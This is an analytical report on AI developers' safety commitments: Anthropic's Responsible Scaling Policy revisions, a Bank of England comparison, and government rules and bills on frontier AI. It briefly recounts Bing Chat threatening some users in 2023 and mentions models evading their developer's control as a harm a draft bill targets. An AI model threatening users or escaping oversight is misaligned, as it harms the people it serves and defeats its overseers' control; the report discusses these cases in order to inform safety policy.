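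The earlier example gives a rough way to weigh these two problems. A test was worth 15.4 per model to a developer that always kept its promise to add safeguards costing 10. If the promised response cost 80, keeping the promise made things worse by 4.8. Suppose a quarter of promises are mistakes of that kind. A developer that is free to revise its promises saves 4.8 on each mistake, but loses 15.4 each time it drops a good promise. The freedom is worth having only if the developer drops fewer than about one in ten of its good promises.

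If a mistaken promise did ten times as much damage, perhaps because a careless rival took the lead during a long pause, freedom to revise would be slightly better even if the developer dropped every good promise it had made. People who disagree about Anthropic's revisions mostly disagree about how much damage a mistaken promise would do and how many good promises the developer would drop.

Frequent revision also makes slow research less valuable. If a developer has a 3 percent chance each month of loosening a particular term, the chance that the term is still intact at the end of a test is 97 percent for a one-month test but only 69 percent for a year-long trial. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although most of them left most terms unchanged.

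### Telling one kind of change from another

Some changes to a commitment only clarify its wording. Others correct an original error, or loosen the commitment because conditions have changed. A change is worrying when it loosens the commitment because a model is getting close to the trigger. An outsider can sort most changes into these types by asking three questions.

1. **Would any plausible finding now lead to a weaker response?** If not, the developer has clarified the promise or tightened it.
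2. **When did the stated reason become true?** If it was already true when the developer made the promise, the developer is correcting an error. If it became true later, outsiders should be able to find the event that made it true.
3. **What was the developer about to decide?** If the change relaxes something that the next model would have needed within weeks, the approach of the trigger is probably part of the explanation.

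People read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it, so a change made when a model is near the trigger may correct an honest mistake. The timing is still suspicious, and it is a reason to ask whether the developer would have made the same change with no model near the trigger. Drafts of the change dated before the model got close would be good evidence that it would have.

### The smaller revisions of the RSP

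Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every version since 2023. These are some of the changes it lists, leaving aside rewordings of the AI research threshold.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: the basic security standard, ASL-2, no longer covers distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers | Models under that standard had not reached harmful thresholds | Correcting an error |
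| March 2025: Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity | Correcting an error, with a trigger near |
| April 2026: Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Readers had found the wording unclear | Clarifying |
| July 2026: at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, instead of everyone with regular clearance | The company was growing, and some of the information was highly sensitive | Loosening because conditions changed |
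| July 2026: Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions in a public Risk Report | Its previous report already did so | Tightening |

Anthropic originally promised to work out how to recognise the next level of danger before it released a model at the current one. It dropped this promise in March 2025, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4. In May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released the model without meeting requirements it had previously promised to meet. Anthropic still promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it.

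A reader could easily have missed this change. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic describes the March version as "minor updates" and mentions a new promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but not the promise that this one replaced. Obsolete later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline (a copy of the policy with the edits marked) linked from that page.

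### Eight days before ASL-3

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and switched ASL-3 on.

The standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Before the amendment, it required protection against Anthropic's own employees, except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The amendment also excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The word therefore refers to a person's permissions, not their skill. If a security test had shown that an engineer with such access could steal the weights, Anthropic would have failed the old standard but not the new one.

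Anthropic argued that ASL-3 had never needed to cover these employees. It said the standard addresses the danger of large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and that only a few employees could steal the model. If this is right, the original commitment was too broad from the start, and the amendment corrects an error. But one thief who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded model. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also objected at the time that criminal gangs, which the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion applied to.

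The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic had amended the policy three times in the 611 days between its first publication and the release of Opus 4. If those dates had been random, the chance of any falling in the last eight days would have been about 4 percent. So the approach of ASL-3 very probably prompted the amendment, either because staff were reading the standard closely or because they couldn't meet it in time.

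Karnofsky's later account gives some support to both explanations. He has said that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it was supposed to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had always assumed it required less.

Anthropic could resolve much of this by disclosing whether it met the old standard on 13 May. If it did, the amendment did not affect Opus 4's protection. If it didn't, and it had already decided that the model needed ASL-3, the policy required temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Greenblatt thought the immediate danger was fairly small but worried more that outsiders had to take the company's compliance on trust. The amendment may well have been justified, but Anthropic was wrong to call it "a minor revision" when it removed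 a class of thieves from the standard.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed the structure of the whole policy.

The largest commitment Anthropic removed was the implied promise to pause. Earlier versions opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the 2025 version, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and neither they nor an adequate substitute was ready, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

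Anthropic also removed the higher safety levels. Under the old policy, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would have needed at least ASL-4 security, enough to protect the weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 in detail. It now thinks listing controls for future models is too rigid, and prefers to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

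In place of these, Anthropic separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the July text, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-funded teams could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security close to Level 4 on RAND's scale, which Anthropic doesn't promise to reach alone.

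The Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports are meant to keep up the pressure the old requirements provided. Anthropic can change a Roadmap goal but says it will try not to lower one simply because it can't meet it. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge significant risks from its models, even if competitors' models pose similar ones. Anthropic said the reports would also address any gap between its own safeguards and its advice to the industry.

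Two narrower promises to delay remain in an appendix. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that meets the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, so the first promise may be closer to taking effect than it was in February. But Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

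### The three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, and they fit different kinds of change.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had assumed that tests would show clearly when a model crossed a threshold. When Anthropic ran the tests, it found a grey zone in which they did not.

The next reason was that the political climate had turned against the government help Anthropic was counting on for the higher thresholds. Anyone can check this change in conditions, but Karnofsky has said it wasn't recent news, so it does little to explain the timing of the revision.

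The last was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. In 2024, RAND had already judged the highest level of security out of reach. Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, and it deserves credit for refusing to.

Anthropic was also getting closer to the higher thresholds. Karnofsky has said that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and Anthropic wanted to restructure the policy before that happened. The rewrite also removed the lower of the old research thresholds, two weeks after Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, long before that model existed. The rewrite therefore seems to have been partly a real correction and partly a loosening of the commitment before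 it was triggered, and no outsider could say how much of it was due to each.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky argues that the old promises were harming safety work. ASL-3 had been a good target because it was difficult but possible. When he looked at how Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, he saw people choosing between long shots that would probably waste their effort and small improvements that would never reach the standard. He compares this to a 5K race, where people run faster when trying to beat their own best time than when trying to beat the world record.

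Karnofsky also thinks that a precise promise can draw effort towards the wrong thing. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a huge file of weights. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He also felt that the threat of a pause put pressure on the company's judgements about its own models.

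Karnofsky preferred to change the policy openly and in advance rather than wait and use the escape clause if it was needed. He expected that if Anthropic used the clause while the evidence was unclear, nobody would be alarmed, and other developers would learn only that they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many people had understood the old policy as binding, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gathers evidence that they had good reason to. When someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, as Odysseus was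 tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

Hubinger has since explained that the comment was about where the policy set its limits and did not mean that those limits would never change. That is a fair reading of the words, but someone deciding whether to trust the company would have cared a great deal about which meaning was intended.

Not all of the critics want the old policy back. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. Both hold that a company can be right to withdraw a promise and still be accountable for having made it, especially if it benefited in the meantime. Habryka thinks Anthropic benefited enormously, because the RSP satisfied people who might otherwise have objected to its work or refused to join the company.

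Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also points out that the policy always allowed revisions, and that few people have given specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, concedes that the company misjudged what the political environment would be like, but thinks the new commitments still matter because outsiders can check more of them.

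So there is less disagreement about the new policy than the argument suggests. The remaining dispute is over how outsiders should treat the next loosening. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is bad in itself. That is reasonable advice for people who can assess the merits, but most outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's security or read its forecasts, so for them some suspicion of any loosening is a sensible precaution.

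Williams and Freund, of the AI policy institute GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive while studying it, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and because the Risk Reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. The rewrite weakened no existing safeguard. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they fear that other companies will copy the looser commitments without the added transparency. They would have liked more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

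They also identify a change in the starting point that may matter more than the missing pause. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if its rivals were careless. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and has Anthropic raise them if its rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two policies might lead to much the same safeguards. But Anthropic says it often won't know, and in those cases the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place while the new one keeps the weaker ones.

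Anthropic announced no pause while the promise was in force. The six-week delay that Amodei described as voluntary came nine months after the company dropped the promise. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at serious cost to itself, but six weeks probably isn't long enough to meet that condition.

### The Bank of England's 7 percent

Central banks face a similar problem, because people take out mortgages and make investments based on what these banks say about future interest rates. In August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent. It said in advance that this guidance would lapse if the Bank came to expect inflation of 2.5 percent or more 18 to 24 months ahead, if the public's expectations of inflation drifted too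 far, or if low rates seriously threatened financial stability.

The Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7 percent, but by January 2014 the published rate was 7.1 percent. The Bank replaced the guidance on 12 February, before the published rate dropped below 7 percent in April. It would now consider the economy's spare capacity, meaning how much more the economy could produce without pushing up inflation, and it expected any rise in interest rates to be gradual.

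The reasons for this revision were much better than its timing, which looked very suspicious because unemployment was only a tenth of a percentage point from the trigger. Productivity had been unexpectedly weak, so firms were hiring more people to produce a given amount, and falling unemployment was a weaker sign of a strong economy than the Bank had assumed. Inflation was at its 2 percent target and pay was rising slowly. Anyone could check all of this in figures from the Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the Bank.

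The Bank did not break its promise either. It had insisted from the start that reaching 7 percent would make it reconsider the rate, not automatically raise it. The rate stayed at 0.5 percent until August 2016, when the Bank cut it. But anyone who had planned for borrowing to become more expensive at 7 percent had relied on the wrong number.

Like Anthropic, the Bank replaced a precise threshold that measured the wrong thing with a vaguer standard that was closer to what mattered. Nobody can observe spare capacity directly, so outsiders found the new guidance harder to apply. But the Bank had two advantages that an AI developer lacks: another organisation measured its trigger, and the Bank earned no profit from a favourable reading.

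### Rules for honest revision

The simplest safeguard is a notice period. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish a new version of its policy before any change took effect. By July 2026 it promised only to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, so it no longer has to give any notice. This change isn't in the policy's log. If Anthropic had had to give thirty days' notice in May 2025, its amendment would have taken effect on 13 June, 22 days after the release of Opus 4. It would have had to meet the old standard, use temporary measures or delay the release. A developer needs a way to act faster if a rule turns out to be dangerous, but it could limit this to emergencies and tell the public immediately.

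Redlines help readers find small edits. As of May 2026, Anthropic's page had them for the minor revisions since May 2025 but not for version 3.0, the largest change. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, so a list of every old promise and what happened to it would be more useful. Williams and Freund had to make roughly that list themselves.

Anthropic already does something like this for its Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former goals with their original wording and target dates. One goal was to find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants do, which Anthropic set in February 2026 for January 2027 and reports completing on 6 October. Anthropic could archive its abandoned commitments the same way. Its August Risk Report also has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, which helps readers who don't follow every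 version.

A developer could also apply the old terms to any model already in training. It would then gain nothing by loosening a rule just before a release, and a researcher studying that model would know which rule applied. OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026, when it judged Astra by its old definition of the Critical level even though it had already announced a new one. This approach is difficult because outsiders don't know when training starts and developers train models in stages, so the developer would have to register each model with an outside reviewer when training begins.

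The same reviewer could report whether the developer was meeting the old term on the day it asked to loosen that term. That would have supplied the fact missing about May 2025. A developer could also copy the Bank of England and list in advance the circumstances that would justify a change.

Finally, loosening a commitment could require more approval than tightening one. Anthropic currently uses the same procedure for both. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company could require the trust's consent, not just its advice, for any change that would weaken the response to a plausible finding. It would have to apply this rule to each term separately, or it could hide a loosening in a package of improvements.

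A serious objection to the stricter procedure is that developers will promise less to begin with if they can easily tighten a promise but can hardly ever loosen it. Karnofsky, for example, has said that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would react to later changes. The stricter procedure therefore suits safeguards that a developer already runs without too much burden, such as ASL-3. For a response that nobody has tried, such as a year-long pause, the developer could set an expiry date when it makes the promise and commit to not changing the terms before then. A researcher could then check whether a study would finish before that date.

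## Commitments held by governments

If a company can rewrite its own commitment, it may drop the promised response before researchers finish the study that could trigger it. A government can make commitments harder to withdraw by promising to act itself when researchers make a particular finding, by requiring companies to write commitments and keep them, or by writing the trigger and the response into law.

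Suppose a trial like the one with 153 novices finds that 25 percent of people complete the laboratory tasks with a new model's help, against 5 percent without it. Most people would find that alarming, but whether anyone would have to act depends on which of these arrangements is in place.

### A map from evidence to policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. Seventeen researchers proposed a different approach in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, and called for a blueprint that maps conditions to candidate policy responses. A condition might be that a model has a certain capability, or that someone has demonstrated a certain harm. With such a blueprint,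 people who disagree about how much AI will increase cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if it does.

The proposal describes this map but doesn't pair any capability with a response. It leaves that to a series of meetings with four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and the blueprint itself. Even a finished list of candidate responses would not be a commitment until a government promised to carry one out.

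The newsletter Transformer noted at the time that the blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments. It challenged everyone calling for evidence-based policy to name the evidence that would persuade them to act, and suggested that those who refused might simply not want regulation.

A slightly larger group returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. Most of that paper is about producing better evidence, through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. It discusses if-then protocols in a few sentences near the end, as a subject for future work. Stanford HAI's interview about the paper, *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy*, advises policymakers to plan how evidence will inform action as well as how to generate it. That is good advice, but the map was no closer to completion than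 ten months earlier.

No government appears to have adopted such a map for AI. Without one, officials could discuss the results of the novice trial, but a researcher could not predict what they would decide.

### The danger of waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call the four milestones "unworkably vague". They argue that a public database of AI risks, which already existed when the proposal came out, reasonably met the first milestone. If nobody can tell when a milestone has been reached, opponents of regulation can always say that it hasn't.

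They also argue that the available evidence is biased towards some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have never happened before, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed during launch after nine successful missions.

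Then there is deliberate delay. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research before anyone regulated them. Casper and colleagues count five authors of the 2024 proposal with industry affiliations that it did not disclose. This is a fair criticism of the disclosure, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. (The *Science* paper lists such affiliations, and itself cites tobacco as a case where an industry exploited uncertainty.)

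Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate *substantive* regulation from *process* regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by making them register a model or report an incident. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

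The break-even rule from earlier supports this distinction. Registering a model is a small burden, so even a small probability of danger justifies it, while a year-long ban requires a much higher probability. But by the same rule, it is a mistake to require a "high evidentiary standard" for every highly committal policy, since the standard should also fall as the possible harm grows.

Both groups want more transparency and more outside testing. They differ mostly on what governments should do before the results are available. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is more convincing on that point because it offers 15 specific measures. By its count, as of February 2025, the EU had adopted most of them and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

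Transformer raised the concern that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed a tripwire. Legislators would not shorten that delay much by only agreeing in advance which findings call for which responses. They would have to authorise the response before the finding arrives.

### The secret threshold in Washington

The closest thing to a government-held trigger is in EO 14409, a US executive order of June 2026. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). To choose the models, national security agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered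 frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for access before they release it to trusted partners.

The order has a trigger, a test, a judge and a response, but the response is only a request for access. The order does not commit the government to any specific safeguard if the assessment goes badly. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres that take no money from AI developers.

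Some secrecy seems reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. But the secrecy extends beyond the test questions. Tucker reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026). Hale reported in September that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had revealed (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

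A government may also be stricter in practice than its written rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that a proposed licensing system, which would require developers to get approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so the novice trial would not meet it. A researcher who found that a model could break into well-defended systems would have more reason to expect officials to react, but could not work out how capable the model must be to meet the threshold or what officials would do if it did.

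### Laws that make companies keep their own promises

Governments have gone much further in getting companies to write commitments. At Seoul in 2024, the British and South Korean governments got the companies to agree to publish a document. Each company would also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them and planned to stay below them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

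The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would take input on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", but no government could penalise them for missing the deadline or ignoring a threshold. Companies could also change their approach as long as they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic signed the clause about not developing a model, but in February 2026 it removed the promise to pause from its own policy, and governments had no way under the Seoul text to prevent the change.

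California, New York and the EU have since added legal force.

| Rules | What a large developer does with its framework | Whether it can change its own trigger | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishes it and follows it | Yes, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publishes it and follows it | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
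| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Gives it to the regulator in full, follows it, and publishes a summary where that helps to reduce the risk | Yes, but it sends the regulator the changes and the reasons for them | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the law behind the code |

SB 53 replaced the more demanding SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, but doesn't specify what they should be. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, so a company that ignored its own threshold and claimed to have followed it could face two violations. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable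 risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule, which was the only standard in the act that the state had written itself.

The EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to companies either way. Signing is one way to show compliance. Signatories define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, describe the safeguards for each tier, and proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The regulator can disagree with that judgement, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines and demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

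The fines differ greatly in how much they could influence a developer. A $1 million fine would hardly change the decision in the earlier example, where the delay costs $1 billion. But for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion, more than the cost of the delay.

Laws of this kind also have a perverse effect, since a company that promises more can be fined for more. A company can respond by keeping its ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. The compliance document is therefore the place to start when checking what Anthropic is legally obliged to do after a finding.

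SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bommasani and colleagues complained in 2024 that thresholds like this lacked solid evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that for process rules, a badly chosen threshold mostly causes some unnecessary paperwork. That is true if the threshold is too low, but one that is too high can let a dangerous model escape the rules completely. This becomes more likely as developers learn to train good models with less computation.

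Under these rules, a developer in California would compare the result of the novice trial with its own threshold. If the threshold were as precise as the sample trigger earlier in this report, a researcher could predict the developer's response fairly well. If it referred only to "significant" help, the developer would have a lot of discretion to decide that 25 percent against 5 percent didn't count. In the EU, the regulator could challenge that decision. In either place, the developer could change the threshold before the trial ended, but it would have to explain why in writing.

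### What Congress is considering

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Proposed laws include a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July bill as a set of national standards for risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary with the size of the developer. The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December.

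Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises what the bill would do.

| Proposal | What could stop a model | Who tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government finds it dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The government can block it |
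| MONITOR Act | The developer doesn't have approval | Independent organisations | The developer can't release it |
| SAFE AI Act | It fails government safety standards, or seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block its release |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay | The government can block its release or use |

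Anthropic's trigger looks the most precise, but much of its precision is in terms that wouldn't decide most cases. The draft gives exact figures for the damage and limits the causes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Most cases would depend on the words "foreseeable" and "imminent", which have no figures attached. A developer could argue, with a good chance of winning, that the novice trial doesn't show anyone is about to make a weapon, because the participants would have succeeded at harmless tasks in a supervised laboratory. Evaluators who did find an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but by then the risk itself might be a bigger problem than the reporting deadline.

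Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic calls the policies sensible. A narrow trigger has some merit, because officials with broad power to block models could use it against a company they dislike. But if the trigger requires an imminent catastrophe, officials would have very little time to respond.

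The MONITOR Act takes the opposite approach. Of the bills, it comes closest to "act unless danger is ruled out", because developers need approval before release. This would matter most when a result is inconclusive, which could in principle be enough to hold a model back. How strict the Act would be in practice depends on the standard for approval. A regulator that approved every model with an inconclusive result would in effect be acting only when danger is shown.

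The SAFE AI Act, unlike the others, directly addresses growth in models' capabilities. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep that growth within set bounds. A finding like METR's, that a company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, could then lead to a legal limit, though the center could also decide not to set one.

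In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would start almost at once but that most of the other measures would take 18 months, about as long as Anthropic took to get from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.2.

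Congress first has to pass a bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Suppose a researcher gives the bills a 20 percent chance of becoming law in time for a study, and thinks the regulator would then act on the result three times in four. The probability of follow-through is then 15 percent, which is below the threshold of about 20 percent that justified a test costing 3 per model in the earlier example. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a study whose only audience is a future regulator is worth running only if it costs little or the researcher has reason to expect a higher chance of follow-through.

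### Thresholds for every company

Developers have also proposed common rules, partly because a company that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States taking the lead.

On 30 November, OpenAI became more specific, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Because the limits would evolve, the education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's principles, concluded that there would really be no limits.

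The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first safety check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough, but OpenAI has not said what the first threshold is or what counts as passing.

One big advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can measure it early in training with little compute. But companies' scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and method. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity might therefore work as a signal to start testing, but would be a poor substitute for the tests. The novice trial would not yet have a defined role in the scheme.

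Amodei proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how far AI could take over its own improvement, and control the pace of progress at the frontier. Some of these requirements, such as admitting evaluators, could apply whether or not tests found a danger. Such a requirement would be easy to predict and might well produce better evidence, but researchers couldn't tell from it what a bad result would lead to.

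### Whether a government can bind its successors

A legislature can't stop a later one from repealing its laws. An executive order is weaker still, because the next president can revoke it without Congress. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and any successor could do the same to EO 14409.

Repealing a law is much harder than amending a safety framework, so a legislature can make a commitment more durable by writing an automatic response into law. In 2011 the US Congress arranged for $1.2 trillion in spending cuts to follow if a committee of its own members failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The committee failed, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months before letting them begin in March 2013. It softened them in several later budget deals, but they still took effect because Congress would have had to pass another law to prevent them.

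Most of the proposed powers over AI only *allow* an official to block a model, so nothing happens if the official does nothing. The US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An official who thinks AI safety concerns are exaggerated, or whose budget Congress has cut, could therefore leave the power unused. The MONITOR Act is the exception, because developers must wait for approval.

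A mistake in an automatic rule is hard to remove. If Congress wrote today's best biology test into a statute, the law might last for twenty years even though the test might be useless within one. It would be safer to put the decision-maker, the deadline and the default in the statute, and let the regulator update the tests. For the novice trial, the law could give the regulator 30 days from receiving the result to either order safeguards or publish its reasons for not ordering them. If it did neither, the safeguards would apply automatically. A researcher still couldn't be sure what the regulator would decide, but an official who wanted to set the finding aside would have to explain why publicly.

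## Building a study around a commitment

Researchers can choose a question whose answer somebody, such as a company or a legislature, has already agreed to act on, though they can't make anyone keep that promise. Some research teams now choose questions this way, but it is hard to tell how much their work would differ without those commitments.

### What commitments have done to research so far

The best-documented case is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. Karnofsky has said that the company's researchers prioritized its classifiers largely because the RSP put pressure on them to make the models hard to jailbreak. Researchers had to invent the classifiers, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, and the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run them too. Karnofsky thinks that without a publicly declared goal, only some of these people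 would have prioritized the work, and the protection would have been weak. He is unsure whether the work deserved all the effort it got.

He calls the effect on security work mixed, because it brought in more staff but may have drawn them away from duller, more useful improvements. The higher safety levels were too far out of reach to guide anyone's work.

One statement from the time supports part of this account. Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams, including security and interpretability, had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. But all of this comes from Anthropic or from someone who now works there.

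Other organisations' documents show that researchers do aim tests at triggers. Amazon's framework has a threshold for fully automating AI research, and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how the company tested a model on research-engineering tasks to see how close it came to that threshold. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations for evaluations that measure the safety levels in its RSP, according to PYMNTS's *AI Evaluation Initiative Could Boost Commercial Adoption*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists three lines of work, on risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring, and says each will directly inform how companies manage risk and how governments track it.

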